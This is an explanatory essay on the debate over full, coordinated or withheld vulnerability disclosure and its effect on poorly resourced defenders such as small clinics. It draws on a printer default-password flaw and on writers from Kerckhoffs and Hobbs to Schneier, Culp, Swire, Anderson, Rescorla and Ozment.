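# Publishing or withholding security methods, and what each does for the defenders with the fewest resources

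## What can be published or withheld, and who are the weakest defenders?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a weakness in a computer system to the system's maker, a few chosen users or the whole public. It is part of a wider question about security methods, which is who should learn how an attack works, how a defence is built or how a detection tool produces its results. People who work in security disagree about the answer. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them, they tend to disagree about when a report comes out, how much detail it contains and who receives it. Part of the dispute is whether secrecy protects defenders with little money and no security staff or leaves them without help.

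### A flaw in an office printer

Researchers at the security company Rapid7 found that an outsider could get the serial number of certain Brother printers over a network, without logging in, and use it to work out the factory-set administrator password. Brother generated these passwords from serial numbers using a fixed procedure, which the researchers had discovered. This and related flaws affected 748 models from five manufacturers. SecurityWeek reported that millions of machines in companies and homes were probably exposed.

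Suppose one of these printers is in a bank's head office and another is behind the reception desk of a clinic with four staff. The bank employs people to read security notices, while the clinic relies on a receptionist who can clear a paper jam. What each owner hears, and when, depends on whom the researcher decides to tell.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. Here, it is the predictable password. An exploit is a working procedure or program that uses the vulnerability, such as a script that reads the printer's serial number and computes the password. CERT/CC also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. The product here is the printer model, which Brother is responsible for repairing. The machine behind the reception desk is an instance, and only whoever looks after it can make it safe.

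A patch is a change the maker issues to remove a vulnerability. Patch delay is the time between the patch becoming available and a given defender installing it, so the same patch can have a delay of a week at the bank and a year at the clinic. Some delays never end. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* calls this a "forever day". It happens when the maker has stopped supporting the product or gone out of business, or when the owner never installs the fix. Brother told Rapid7 that new firmware, the software built into the machine, could not fully remove the printers' password flaw, and it changed its manufacturing process instead. Owners of older printers can still replace the factory password by hand, but they have to know there is a reason to.

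"Zero-day" is a more ambiguous term. CERT/CC lists three meanings each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack, depending on whether the maker did not yet know, no fix yet existed or the public did not yet know. In an argument about secrecy, the useful sense is a vulnerability that attackers use before it is publicly known. Rapid7 spent thirteen months working with Brother and JPCERT/CC, the Japanese coordination centre, before it published. If a criminal had worked out the password procedure during those months, printer owners would have faced a zero-day. This would have been a case of rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a method that someone else holds in secret.

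### Disclosure and its deadlines

Secrecy, or withholding, means not publishing the method, though the finder may tell some parties privately. A private channel is any route by which selected defenders learn of a method before the public does. Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the product's maker first and publishing once a patch is released or a deadline passes.

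CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the reasons for each choice. A finder who tells nobody hopes that attackers will not discover the flaw. A maker may prefer to tell only its own customers, but for a widely sold product that is often impractical because the maker cannot reach everyone who uses it. A clinic that bought its printer in a shop, for example, will not be on the maker's customer list. Full disclosure lets buyers see how bad the problem is, press the maker for a repair and take their own precautions, and it lets other researchers check the finding. Limited disclosure is a compromise in which the public learns enough to guard against the flaw, but the finder withholds the exploit code to slow attackers down. CERT/CC adds that good data on the results of silence are hard to get, since the flaws are hidden by definition.

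Coordinated disclosure needs a deadline, because without one a maker could put off the repair indefinitely. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2026 taxonomy of disclosure practices, describes how finders turned to full disclosure after companies ignored their reports. The most widely copied deadline is that of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives the maker 90 days from the first report to produce a patch. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. A patch on day 83, for example, leads to publication on day 113. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details that day. A maker that needs a little longer can ask for up to 14 extra days, and publication then falls on day 120. If attackers are already using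 the flaw, the maker has 7 days instead of 90.

The clinic's safety depends on the gap between the patch's release and the publication of the details. If the clinic takes three weeks to install the patch, it closes the hole before anyone can learn the method from Project Zero. If it takes 90 days, it is exposed for two months to anyone who reads the published details. The gap falls to 16 days if the maker uses all 14 of its extra days, and if the maker misses the deadline, neither the clinic nor the bank gets any gap. Other organisations set different deadlines. The same taxonomy lists 45 days as CERT/CC's default and 120 days for ZDI, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers.

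### Attacks, defences and detectors

The printer researcher holds a method of attack. The same dispute also arises over the design of a defence, such as the way a cipher scrambles a message or a factory assigns its passwords. It arises over detectors too, which are tools for judging whether AI made or altered a piece of media or text. Detector exposure is how much outsiders can learn about a detector. They may know only that it exists, they may be able to submit files and see the verdicts, or they may hold a full copy of the model.

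The best-known rule about secrecy in security concerns the design of defences. Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883, listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system should not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. This applied to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, but not to the key, which is the information that two correspondents agree on and can change at will. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern wording, which is that a cipher system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and that its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

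Kerckhoffs's reason had much to do with who gets protected. If a cipher has to stay secret, an army can entrust it to only a few people, because every battle puts someone who holds the codebook at risk of capture. He wrote that this more or less confined enciphered messages to commanders-in-chief, while France's better generals also wanted ciphers for the officers in charge of columns and posts. If a system was safe to teach openly in military schools, an army could give it to everyone.

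Brother's password procedure fails Kerckhoffs's test. An outsider could obtain the serial numbers, so the passwords' security depended on nobody learning the procedure. Petitcolas takes from Kerckhoffs the more general advice to keep secrets few and easy to replace. The printers relied on only one secret, but Brother could not replace it in machines it had already sold.

The principle does not require people to publish everything, including attacks. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, calls it a basic rule of cryptography to use published algorithms, which is advice on choosing a cipher. Strictly, the principle requires only that designers assume the enemy knows the system, and they need not publish it. Neither version helps the researcher with the printer decide whether to publish the attack. The bad design is already in offices and homes, and it stays bad either way. Publishing the attack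 changes which attackers and which owners know about it, and a rule for designing ciphers can't be used to judge whether that change is for the better.

Kerckhoffs did defend publishing attacks, on the separate ground that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give away the key. He showed in print how to break ciphers of his day and denied that this made him a bad citizen. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe's preface to a reprint of the English translation, treats him as an early champion of publishing offensive research. But he was writing for an army, and he had heard that its ministry was seriously thinking of replacing its code dictionary. An institution that can change its cipher plainly gains from learning that the cipher is weak. The benefit is less obvious for a clinic that learns its printer is insecure but may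 be unable to fix or replace it.

The principle applies less well to detectors than to ciphers. After a leak, a cipher's users can change the key. Many detectors have no obvious equivalent of a key, and an outsider who obtains one learns its decision rule.

### The security poverty line

An under-resourced defender is a person or organisation short of the money, staff or influence needed for basic security. The idea owes much to Wendy Nather, a security specialist who coined the phrase "security poverty line" and explained it in *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), a post on her blog, Idoneous Security. Organisations below the line cannot afford effective security, usually because they have too little money for IT of any kind.

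Nather describes how a shortage of resources makes itself worse. An organisation with one IT employee, or a borrowed one, has nobody to maintain its systems, because that person spends the day dealing with emergencies. It relies on outside suppliers, so it loses control over its own security and lets them make decisions about risk that it ought to make itself. It runs old machines until they break. Her rough survey of what $2,000 would buy, already a large sum for many of these organisations, found mostly the oldest and least effective kind of protection: firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner to report "what's wrong with your systems that you can't afford to fix". Free software doesn't solve the problem, since somebody has to install and maintain it, and she asks who at a dentist's office would know how. She also rejects the idea that these organisations simply don't care enough, since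 untangling a set of old systems can double the cost of moving to new ones.

Defenders can lack more than money. Nather added expertise and capability to the list in a later talk, according to a summary by Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges. Capability includes having enough influence to overcome whatever is blocking a repair. A bank can put pressure on a printer supplier in a way that a clinic cannot. Even a willing buyer would struggle to know what to ask for. Security experts surveyed about the minimum set of tools gave lists ranging from four items to thirty-one.

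Jisc's summary also distinguishes "awareness" from "capability", which divides under-resourced defenders into two groups. Some lack knowledge, like the clinic where nobody has heard about the printer flaw, though changing the password might take the receptionist ten minutes. Others know about a flaw but cannot act. The owner of a second clinic has read the notice, but a contractor holds the administrator account and does not return calls, or the flaw is in a scanner that the clinic cannot switch off and cannot afford to replace. CERT/CC treats never installing a fix as the owner's choice, and sometimes a reasonable one where other safeguards are in place, but owners below the poverty line may have little choice. The groups also overlap, and a warning can move a clinic from the first to the second without making it any safer.

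### Two claims about secrecy

One claim is that secrecy protects the weakest defenders because they cannot patch. CERT/CC, which favours coordination, accepts in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that users deserve to know about flaws in what they use, but holds that quick disclosure without review and mitigation only exposes the public to attack. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order from the American cybersecurity agency to federal departments, likewise cites the danger that attackers will exploit a flaw before its owner can address it. That danger may last days for a well-staffed department, but it never ends for a clinic that never patches, and every published method adds to what attackers can use against the clinic. The argument depends heavily on low-skill attackers, who can use published methods but cannot develop them, and so could not use a withheld method against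 the clinic.

The rival claim is that secrecy fails the weakest defenders because only they are left uninformed. Capable attackers find the flaw themselves or hear of it through a leak, and large firms hear of it through private channels. CISA makes part of this argument in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and with Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. It says that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may discover the flaw independently and a leak becomes more likely as more parties share the secret. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, warned that in extreme cases attackers can know about a problem long before most defenders do. Secrecy also does harm when a patch exists. CERT/CC observes that people often install a patch because they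 have learned that a flaw exists, and that far fewer install a "silent fix", which the maker includes in an update without mentioning the flaw.

Advocates of secrecy and advocates of publication often have different clinics in mind. The case for secrecy is strongest for a clinic that knows about a weakness but cannot fix it, and the case for publication is strongest for one that would change its password tomorrow if told to. Advocates of secrecy are also betting that most of the people who would attack the clinic will not learn the method unless someone publishes it, while advocates of publication are betting that enough of them already know it or soon will.

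## Who has argued for publication and who for secrecy, and what did they say about the weak?

The assumption that attackers already know the secret is older than computers. In 1851, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks made by Bramah and Chubb, two English firms with a high reputation for security. Some people thought it dangerous to discuss openly how safe a lock was. Hobbs and George Dodd answered them in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, a handbook of 1853, and advocates of publication still refer to that answer. The wording may not be Hobbs's own, since Dodd compiled the book, partly from Hobbs's papers, and Charles Tomlinson edited it, though Hobbs corrected the proofs.

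They argued that burglars already know which locks are weak and honest owners don't, so silence keeps only the owners uninformed. An owner who learns the truth can take precautions, and discussion prompts inventors to design better locks. They concluded that publication does more good than harm. They compared it with a recent exposure of how London milkmen adulterated their milk, which taught the milkmen nothing new but led customers to look more carefully at what they bought.

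In Hobbs and Dodd's argument, the weak are "those who might suffer by ignorance", and the remedy is information. They don't mention in this passage an owner who learns that his lock is bad but can't afford another.

The premise about burglars is also doubtful for the Bramah lock that made Hobbs famous, which took him sixteen days to pick. According to a Mr Smyth, who defended the lock, Hobbs's best workman failed to pick an ordinary Bramah box lock, and another man failed after a year of evening attempts. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, a Victorian work, Price complained that Hobbs had taught the method to every lock-picker in England with the tools and dexterity to use it. Price added that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but that luckily very few people knew. If he was right, a published method can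 stay nearly secret for years until somebody makes it famous.

### Bugtraq and the people who do not keep up

In computing, the case for publication grew out of impatience with software makers. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, traces this to the early years of CERT/CC, which was founded in 1988 and published a flaw only once a fix was ready. The makers therefore had no reason to hurry. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some makers threatened the researchers who had found them. Researchers began to publish the details themselves on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Fisher (2003), in *When to Shed Light*, writes that the lists were also meant to give administrators early information about problems in their software.

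Schneier called this second effect "democratization". Knowledge that had reached only researchers and well-connected hackers now reached everyone at the same time. His argument addresses inequality among defenders, but only inequality in their connections. Anyone could read Bugtraq, but a clinic's receptionist was unlikely to read it or to know what to do with a post about a buffer overflow.

In the summer of 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through Microsoft's web server software. Critics blamed the security company eEye, which had published a detailed account of the flaw. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, disagreed in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001). He pointed out that somebody had written an earlier worm for a different flaw in the same software, even though nobody had published the details of that flaw. Code Red also used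 a more sophisticated attack than the one eEye described. Levy accepted that the announcement of the flaw had triggered the worm's release, but he thought Microsoft's own notice was just as likely a trigger as eEye's.

He spent the rest of the essay on the proposed alternative, a closed group of makers, security firms and experts who would share the details while the public learned only that a flaw existed. He argued that any group that large would leak, and named three flaws that had already reached the underground even with smaller groups involved. He also asked whether membership would extend to the security staff of the hundred largest companies or the thousand largest. One alliance linked to CERT charged $2,500 a year for advance notice, which an attacker with a business name and a post-office box could pay. People who write free security tools would presumably be left out.

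This is the argument for publication most relevant to small organisations. A private channel admits defenders based on their money and standing, and $2,500 is more than the whole security budget that Nather priced ten years later. The channel would have excluded the clinic, and a criminal might still have got in.

Levy (2001) had been even franker about the harm of publication five days earlier on Bugtraq. In *Re: Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, he wrote that detailed disclosure benefits security-conscious people and, in the short term, hurts those who don't keep up. He hoped that it would help them too in the longer term. He called it "doubtful" that the security-conscious would give up their benefit to spare the others.

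Levy didn't explain how the longer-term help would arrive, but Schneier did. Schneier's *Debating Full Disclosure* (January 2007) argues that a flaw is largely an externality for a software company, meaning that users bear most of the harm. Bad publicity, however, does hurt the company. Companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. They made repairs only when researchers published complete details, which made the publicity bad enough. Schneier thought coordinated disclosure was a good idea, but that even this works only as long as the researcher can threaten to publish.

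If he is right, the clinic gains from publication even if nobody there reads what is published, because the threat of publication produces a patch that would not otherwise exist, though somebody still has to install it. His other argument applies less to the clinic. He wrote that secrecy prevents people from accurately assessing their own risk, and he wanted the information so that he could choose what to buy and put pressure on sellers. A cryptographer who runs a security company is more likely to use the information this way than most people who buy printers.

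Schneier had also made two large concessions in 2001. He thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, because they let anyone attack regardless of skill. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody can easily fix and whose failure would cause serious harm. A scanner that a clinic can neither repair nor replace looks like a similar case, though a well-staffed hospital might be able to protect the same scanner. Schneier doesn't say whether "cannot be easily fixed" describes the product or the owner, so it is unclear whether his exception covers the clinic.

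### Information anarchy

The best-known reply to the disclosure camp came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, published two months after Levy's essay, Culp (2001) argued that complex software will always have flaws, so what matters is how people handle them. Five recent worms, including Code Red, had used flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code. Patches already existed, some for as long as a year, but few people had installed them. Culp argued that administrators don't need to know how to exploit a flaw in order to patch it, just as a person with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause headaches. He concluded that researchers should stop publishing instructions that let even novices build destructive worms.

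Culp still wanted researchers to publish which products a flaw affected, what an attacker could do with it and how to guard against it. That is nearly everything a clinic could use. His argument also assumed slow patching like the clinic's. If people patch badly, he argued, it becomes doubly important to be careful with dangerous information. He blamed the slowness on a patching process that makers needed to simplify, and he did not discuss users who lack the staff to patch at all.

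Culp says that all five worms, including Code Red, used the techniques researchers had published. Levy, whose account is more specific, says that Code Red did not. Neither man could know whether the worm would have appeared if eEye had published less.

Advocates of publication had good replies to the rest. Schneier noted that Culp had asked researchers to keep details to themselves without promising that Microsoft would promptly fix what they reported. Levy had already pointed out in his message to Bugtraq that if only the maker knows the details, nobody else can check that the patch works or write a program that finds vulnerable machines, and nobody can help when the maker has gone out of business. These losses would affect the clinic through whoever looks after its computers. Vidstrom (2002), in *Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*, added that an attacker usually has the spare time to work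 out a missing detail, while an overworked administrator usually doesn't.

The Register's hostile article *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it. In a published reply, which Smith excerpted in *Answer to Microsoft’s Culp ‘information anarchy’ comments*, Levy wrote that Culp seemed more comfortable with an "information dictatorship" or an "information oligarchy".

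### Ranum and the armies of script kiddies

Marcus Ranum, who built some of the first commercial firewalls, had been attacking disclosure for longer than Culp and more enthusiastically. IT World Canada reported that in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in 2000, he said disclosure only encouraged "armies of script kiddies", meaning low-skill attackers. On a mailing list that September, Ranum (2000) compared disclosure to teaching drivers about air bags by forcing cars off the road with a dump truck. He wrote that car makers use crash test dummies, while "Full disclosure fans experiment on unaware, innocent people."

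Ranum's fullest statement is *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007), which appeared alongside Schneier's essay. Advocates had promised that publication would force makers to produce better software, but after more than ten years the rate of new vulnerabilities looked roughly constant to him. He argues that the people who publish get fame and free marketing while the typical customer, whom he accuses them of regarding as "an unsophisticated rube", carries the extra risk, and he concludes that they should stop publishing.

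Readers of Schneier's blog quickly pointed out that Ranum shows at most that security hasn't improved and that some researchers are vain, which doesn't prove that security would have been better without disclosure. He conceded that Microsoft and Oracle had spent huge sums on security, but his evidence that the spending had achieved little was how things looked "from where I sit". He had made a similar argument in 2000, citing rising measured losses. *Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column from August of that year, objected that the number of connected machines had grown much faster than the number of attacks. The columnist admitted that people "occasionally get hurt" and proposed educating the general public, though that would be difficult with people who don't install patches.

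Ranum's own remedy suits such people better. *Script Kiddiez Suck*, a set of slides he wrote after the Black Hat speech, describes an ideal course in which a researcher tells the maker about a flaw, and the maker repairs it quietly and sends out the patch if attackers find the flaw themselves. Software would update itself, and he predicted that this would make the dispute obsolete within five years. A clinic with no IT staff would benefit a great deal. But the scheme relies on makers to repair flaws that nobody is threatening to publish, which Schneier says they won't do. It also doesn't help when no update can remove the flaw, as with Brother's printer passwords.

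Weld Pond, a pseudonymous researcher, gave the best answer to the 2000 speech in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* He agreed that ending disclosure would mean fewer script kiddies, but said that "far worse" attackers would take their place, who could find or buy flaws and use them for months while nobody else knew. He also admitted that many users never get the information they need. On his account, secrecy removes many crude attackers but gives a few skilled ones more freedom. That is bad for a bank with something worth a skilled attacker's time, but it might be good for a clinic that only crude attackers would bother with.

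A security columnist at InfoWorld, once a strong advocate of full disclosure, came to favour coordinated disclosure instead. He reasoned that before publication perhaps a dozen people know a method, and they have to use it sparingly to avoid being noticed. After publication, every interested attacker has it, and a worm may reach every vulnerable machine within days. Fewer than half of administrators patch in the first month, and some machines never get a patch. He acknowledged that the dozen was a guess, and his argument depends heavily on it. *Address bar and the sea of darkness* (2010) disputes the assumption behind such guesses, that two people seldom find the same flaw and the original finder therefore controls who knows about it.

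### Lindstrom and Johnson

The dispute continued in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released attack tools taken from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked Pete Lindstrom and Kevin Johnson to argue the two sides, according to *Full disclosure debate…. again?* (2017), a post from Johnson's company, Secure Ideas.

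Lindstrom (2017), in *Does Fully Disclosed Mean Fully Exposed?*, argued that the supply of flaws is practically endless, so finding a few more hardly reduces it. In his view, whether an attack happens depends on how much effort it takes, and published exploits make that effort trivial. He also argued that patching ties up scarce resources and mostly closes holes that nobody would have used, citing Microsoft's count for 2015, in which attackers never exploited 391 of 415 disclosed and patched vulnerabilities. He concluded that defenders should publish as little as possible and look for protection that works whether or not they have patched.

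Lindstrom's figures can also be used to argue against him. All 415 flaws were public, yet attackers didn't use 94 per cent of them, so disclosing a flaw does not usually lead to an attack. Attackers used 12 of the other 24 before a patch existed, as his opponents would expect. But Lindstrom objected mainly to published exploits, and the count doesn't show how many of the 415 flaws had one.

A small organisation could adopt some of his alternatives, such as taking administrator rights away from ordinary users. Others, such as isolating systems from one another or using machine learning to spot intruders, require a security department.

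Johnson (2017), in *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity*, took the NSA leak as proof that secrets get out even from those best placed to keep them. The agency had collected software flaws without telling the makers, and the Shadow Brokers released its tools. WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files for ransom, used two of those tools to infect a reported 240,000 machines on its first day. Johnson argued that everyone would have been safer if whoever found the flaws had told both the makers and the public. Lindstrom's side can read the same events differently, since Johnson himself says the attacks spiked when the tools became public.

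Johnson is unusual in raising the problem of small organisations. Equifax, a large American credit bureau, had failed to repair a flaw for six months while attackers were using it. He asked how anyone could expect smaller companies to do better if one with Equifax's resources couldn't. He still thought the benefits of disclosure outweighed this problem, because makers release patches sooner, each organisation can decide what matters most to it, and outsiders help. Within hours of the leak, volunteers had written rules for detecting the attacks. These were useful to anyone who ran an intrusion detection system, but he doesn't explain how organisations without one would benefit.

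### Whose users?

Nearly all these writers claim to speak for the ordinary user. Culp wrote that a software maker's most important responsibility is to its customers, Ranum wrote that most computer users wish the researchers would find some other use for their talents, and Schneier wrote as one of "the user community". *Address bar and the sea of darkness* observes that each side says it wants to keep users safe and accuses the other of pretending. There is little evidence of what users themselves want. Vidstrom cites a poll in which 87 per cent thought software makers deliberately neglected security for short-term profit, but the respondents were visitors to a security website.

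They also tend to write as if all users were alike and all attackers were alike. Ranum's slides name three "players" (hackers, vendors and end users) and give each a single set of motives. Schneier's 2007 essay refers to "the bad guys" and "the rest of us". But attackers differ in skill and in what they want to attack, and users differ in whether they hear a warning and can act on it. The right choice may therefore change from one flaw to the next, which makes it hard to defend either publication or secrecy as a principle.

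Some writers distinguished between attackers. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, which criticizes disclosure, includes the line "Not all bad guys are created equal". But distinguishing between attackers can also lead writers to overlook the weak. In the comments under Schneier's essay, one reader described a flaw that nobody seemed to be using until a researcher published it and a teenager wreaked havoc. Another replied that nobody could know it was unused, that a professional would quietly rob one bank with it, and that teenagers weren't the people to worry about. Vidstrom likewise called script kiddies "a decoy", since they mostly deface websites. A bank would rank its attackers this way, but a clinic that has to close for two days because of a teenager's worm would not. Vidstrom told companies that hold sensitive information and can't afford security that their business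 "isn't profitable enough in the first place", but that advice is of little use to a charity.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. None of these essays establishes whether attacks rise after publication and hit people attackers would otherwise have left alone, how long secrets last, or whether the poorest owners can act on a warning.

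## Under what conditions does publication protect a defender better than secrecy?

Computer security specialists say that "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers and intelligence officers say that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, argued that each slogan suits the situation it came from, and he set out to identify how those situations differ.

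He starts from two effects of publication. It may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them how to repair the weakness or alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
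| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read. Its supporters assume that publishing the code helps defenders a lot and attackers little. The military assumes that disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little. Publishing information that is in the public domain makes little difference to either side. Information sharing is harder to judge because the same facts help both sides. Swire's example is the FBI and the CIA deciding what to pass to each other.

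The printer flaw looks like the hard case because publication can help both sides. A thief can use the password procedure, and an owner who hears of it can change the password. But if a clinic can't act on the warning, publication helps only the thief, so for that clinic the flaw belongs in the military box of Swire's matrix. The matrix rates a disclosure for defenders as a whole, but the rating can differ from one defender to the next.

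### What attackers learn from each attempt

Swire used an example in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), to explain the military view. A pit on a garden path is covered with leaves and has a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser falls in, but if he survives or his friends hear him fall, the next one can avoid it. Concealment therefore works best against a first attack and becomes less effective as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each and talk to one another. A defender can restore some of the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones. Some defences also reveal very little when attacked. For example, a burglar may never notice a hidden camera, however often he comes.

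Firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers are more like the pit than the camera, because attackers can easily test them again and again. In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004) objected that this is true of every program, since an attacker with one copy can run it as often as he likes. Swire replied that an attacker may not have a copy, for instance when the program runs on somebody else's machine and he can reach it only occasionally. That exception doesn't apply to the printers, because anyone could buy one, study it at home and use what they learned against the same model in any office.

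Defenders have trouble judging how much attackers learn. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure*, Adam Shostack warned that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate. A long period without published attacks can mislead defenders. The design of the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs stayed fairly obscure for most of twenty years because few people outside the payment industry paid it any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective, according to the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson.

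### Who can hear a secret and who can give an order

Swire also concludes that publication helps defenders more when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to make them act. Printer owners fit that description closely. An army, by contrast, knows who its soldiers are, can tell them about a weakness without telling anyone else, and can order them to fix it, so publication adds little for its own side.

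The lack of a chain of command is a weaker argument for publication than the other two. CISA can order a federal department to fix its systems, but nobody has that authority over the clinic's receptionist. This means a secret order can't protect the clinic, but a public notice can't make the receptionist act either.

Swire also lists three assumptions of the open-source position: that publication gives attackers little help, that it improves the design of defences, and that it spreads good defences to other people. He thinks each sometimes fails. He compares the first assumption with the theory that share prices already reflect everything anyone knows. If attackers are as well informed as the market in that theory, they learn nothing from a published flaw. Shostack replied that attackers don't need to know everything, only enough to work out the rest, and that it is hard to know how well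 the underground market in flaws spreads information. Both men treat attackers as a single market, but skilled attackers may already know about a flaw that is new to low-skill ones.

### When openness helps both sides equally

There is a mathematical argument that letting outsiders read a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, makes the program neither safer nor less safe. The argument applies to the design of software, not to single flaws in it. Anderson proved the theorem in 2002 and describes it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005).

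The proof starts from the observation that people testing a program find the obvious bugs first, and the remaining bugs take longer and longer to find. Anderson gives each bug a rate of discovery, E, so that the chance of missing it in t random tests is e^(−Et). After a long period of testing, the surviving bugs together produce a failure rate of roughly c/t, where c reflects the quality of the original code, so doubling the amount of testing roughly halves the failure rate.

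Suppose the maker now hides the source code, and every bug becomes λ times harder to find. If λ is 5, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find now takes 50. An attacker's attempts are λ times less productive, which would reduce his success rate to c/(λt) if the program contained the same bugs as before. But the testers were also working without the code, so their t hours accomplished only as much as t/λ hours with it, and they left λ times as much for the attacker to find. The two factors cancel, and the rate is c/t again.

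Anderson's theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. He did not think real systems meet these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold mobile-phone licences under slightly different rules raised very different sums. Such a theorem is still useful because it shows which conditions to examine.

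The clinic doesn't meet the last condition because it installs patches late. Anderson thought such delays might be the dominant factor in network security, since most attacks used published flaws that already had patches. His result therefore applies better to comparing two makers than to comparing a bank with a clinic.

He also gives a reason to doubt that finding bugs achieves much. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one of them and should find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a thousand.

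### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's reply

Eric Rescorla had drawn a blunter conclusion. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who is the first person anywhere to discover a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker issues a patch and an announcement together, and attackers go after everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks Cpub. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of private attacks, costing Cpriv, and then somebody notices, the flaw becomes public and Cpub follows anyway. With p as the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if

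p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, publication protects defenders better only when p, the probability that someone else will rediscover the flaw, exceeds 80 per cent. Even if they do just as much damage, p must exceed 50 per cent. Rescorla makes these thresholds easier to meet by assuming that every rediscoverer is an attacker.

He then estimated p from a public database of flaws. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should find fewer as it aged. He found no statistically significant decline in any of the four operating systems he examined, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also sorted 1,391 flaws by their age at discovery. The figures most favourable to disclosure gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, so half would still be undiscovered after that time. The data were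 equally consistent with no decline, in which case the supply is practically endless, p is close to zero and reporting a flaw only creates attacks.

Even in the favourable case, where every flaw comes out eventually and p is 1, Rescorla argues that reporting may not be the better choice, because future harm counts for less than harm today. Discounting future harm at 3 to 12 per cent a year, he calculates that reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does 12 to 52 per cent more harm than discovery by a researcher. He thought this unlikely, because attackers who use a flaw widely soon reveal it. The argument has some force for a clinic that runs machines until they break, since a printer may break before a flaw that stays hidden for three years is found.

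This argument depends heavily on slow patching. Rescorla says that Cpub would be lower, and disclosure would look better, if more people patched automatically. He also expects private attackers to prefer valuable targets, whereas a worm built after publication attacks machines regardless of their value. So Cpriv falls mostly on organisations like the bank, and much of Cpub falls on organisations like the clinic. His inequality adds the two together, so disclosure could pass the test for a society as a whole and still leave its clinics worse off.

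Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, disputed the estimate of p in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). He searched Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 for flaws that two or more people had reported independently while Microsoft was still working on the patch. He confirmed that the reports were independent from the finders' own publications or by writing to them. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited anyone, 14 (7.7 per cent) had more than one independent finder. In one case the second report arrived nine days after the first.

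Ozment thinks the true rate is higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report and the count stops when the patch appears. He says people would find the same flaws because they use similar tools, examine the same small security-critical parts of a program, and rush to look for each new type of mistake once somebody describes it. That contradicts Rescorla's assumption that discovery is random. Ozment also found signs that the supply of flaws in OpenBSD, another operating system, was shrinking, but he didn't regard them as conclusive.

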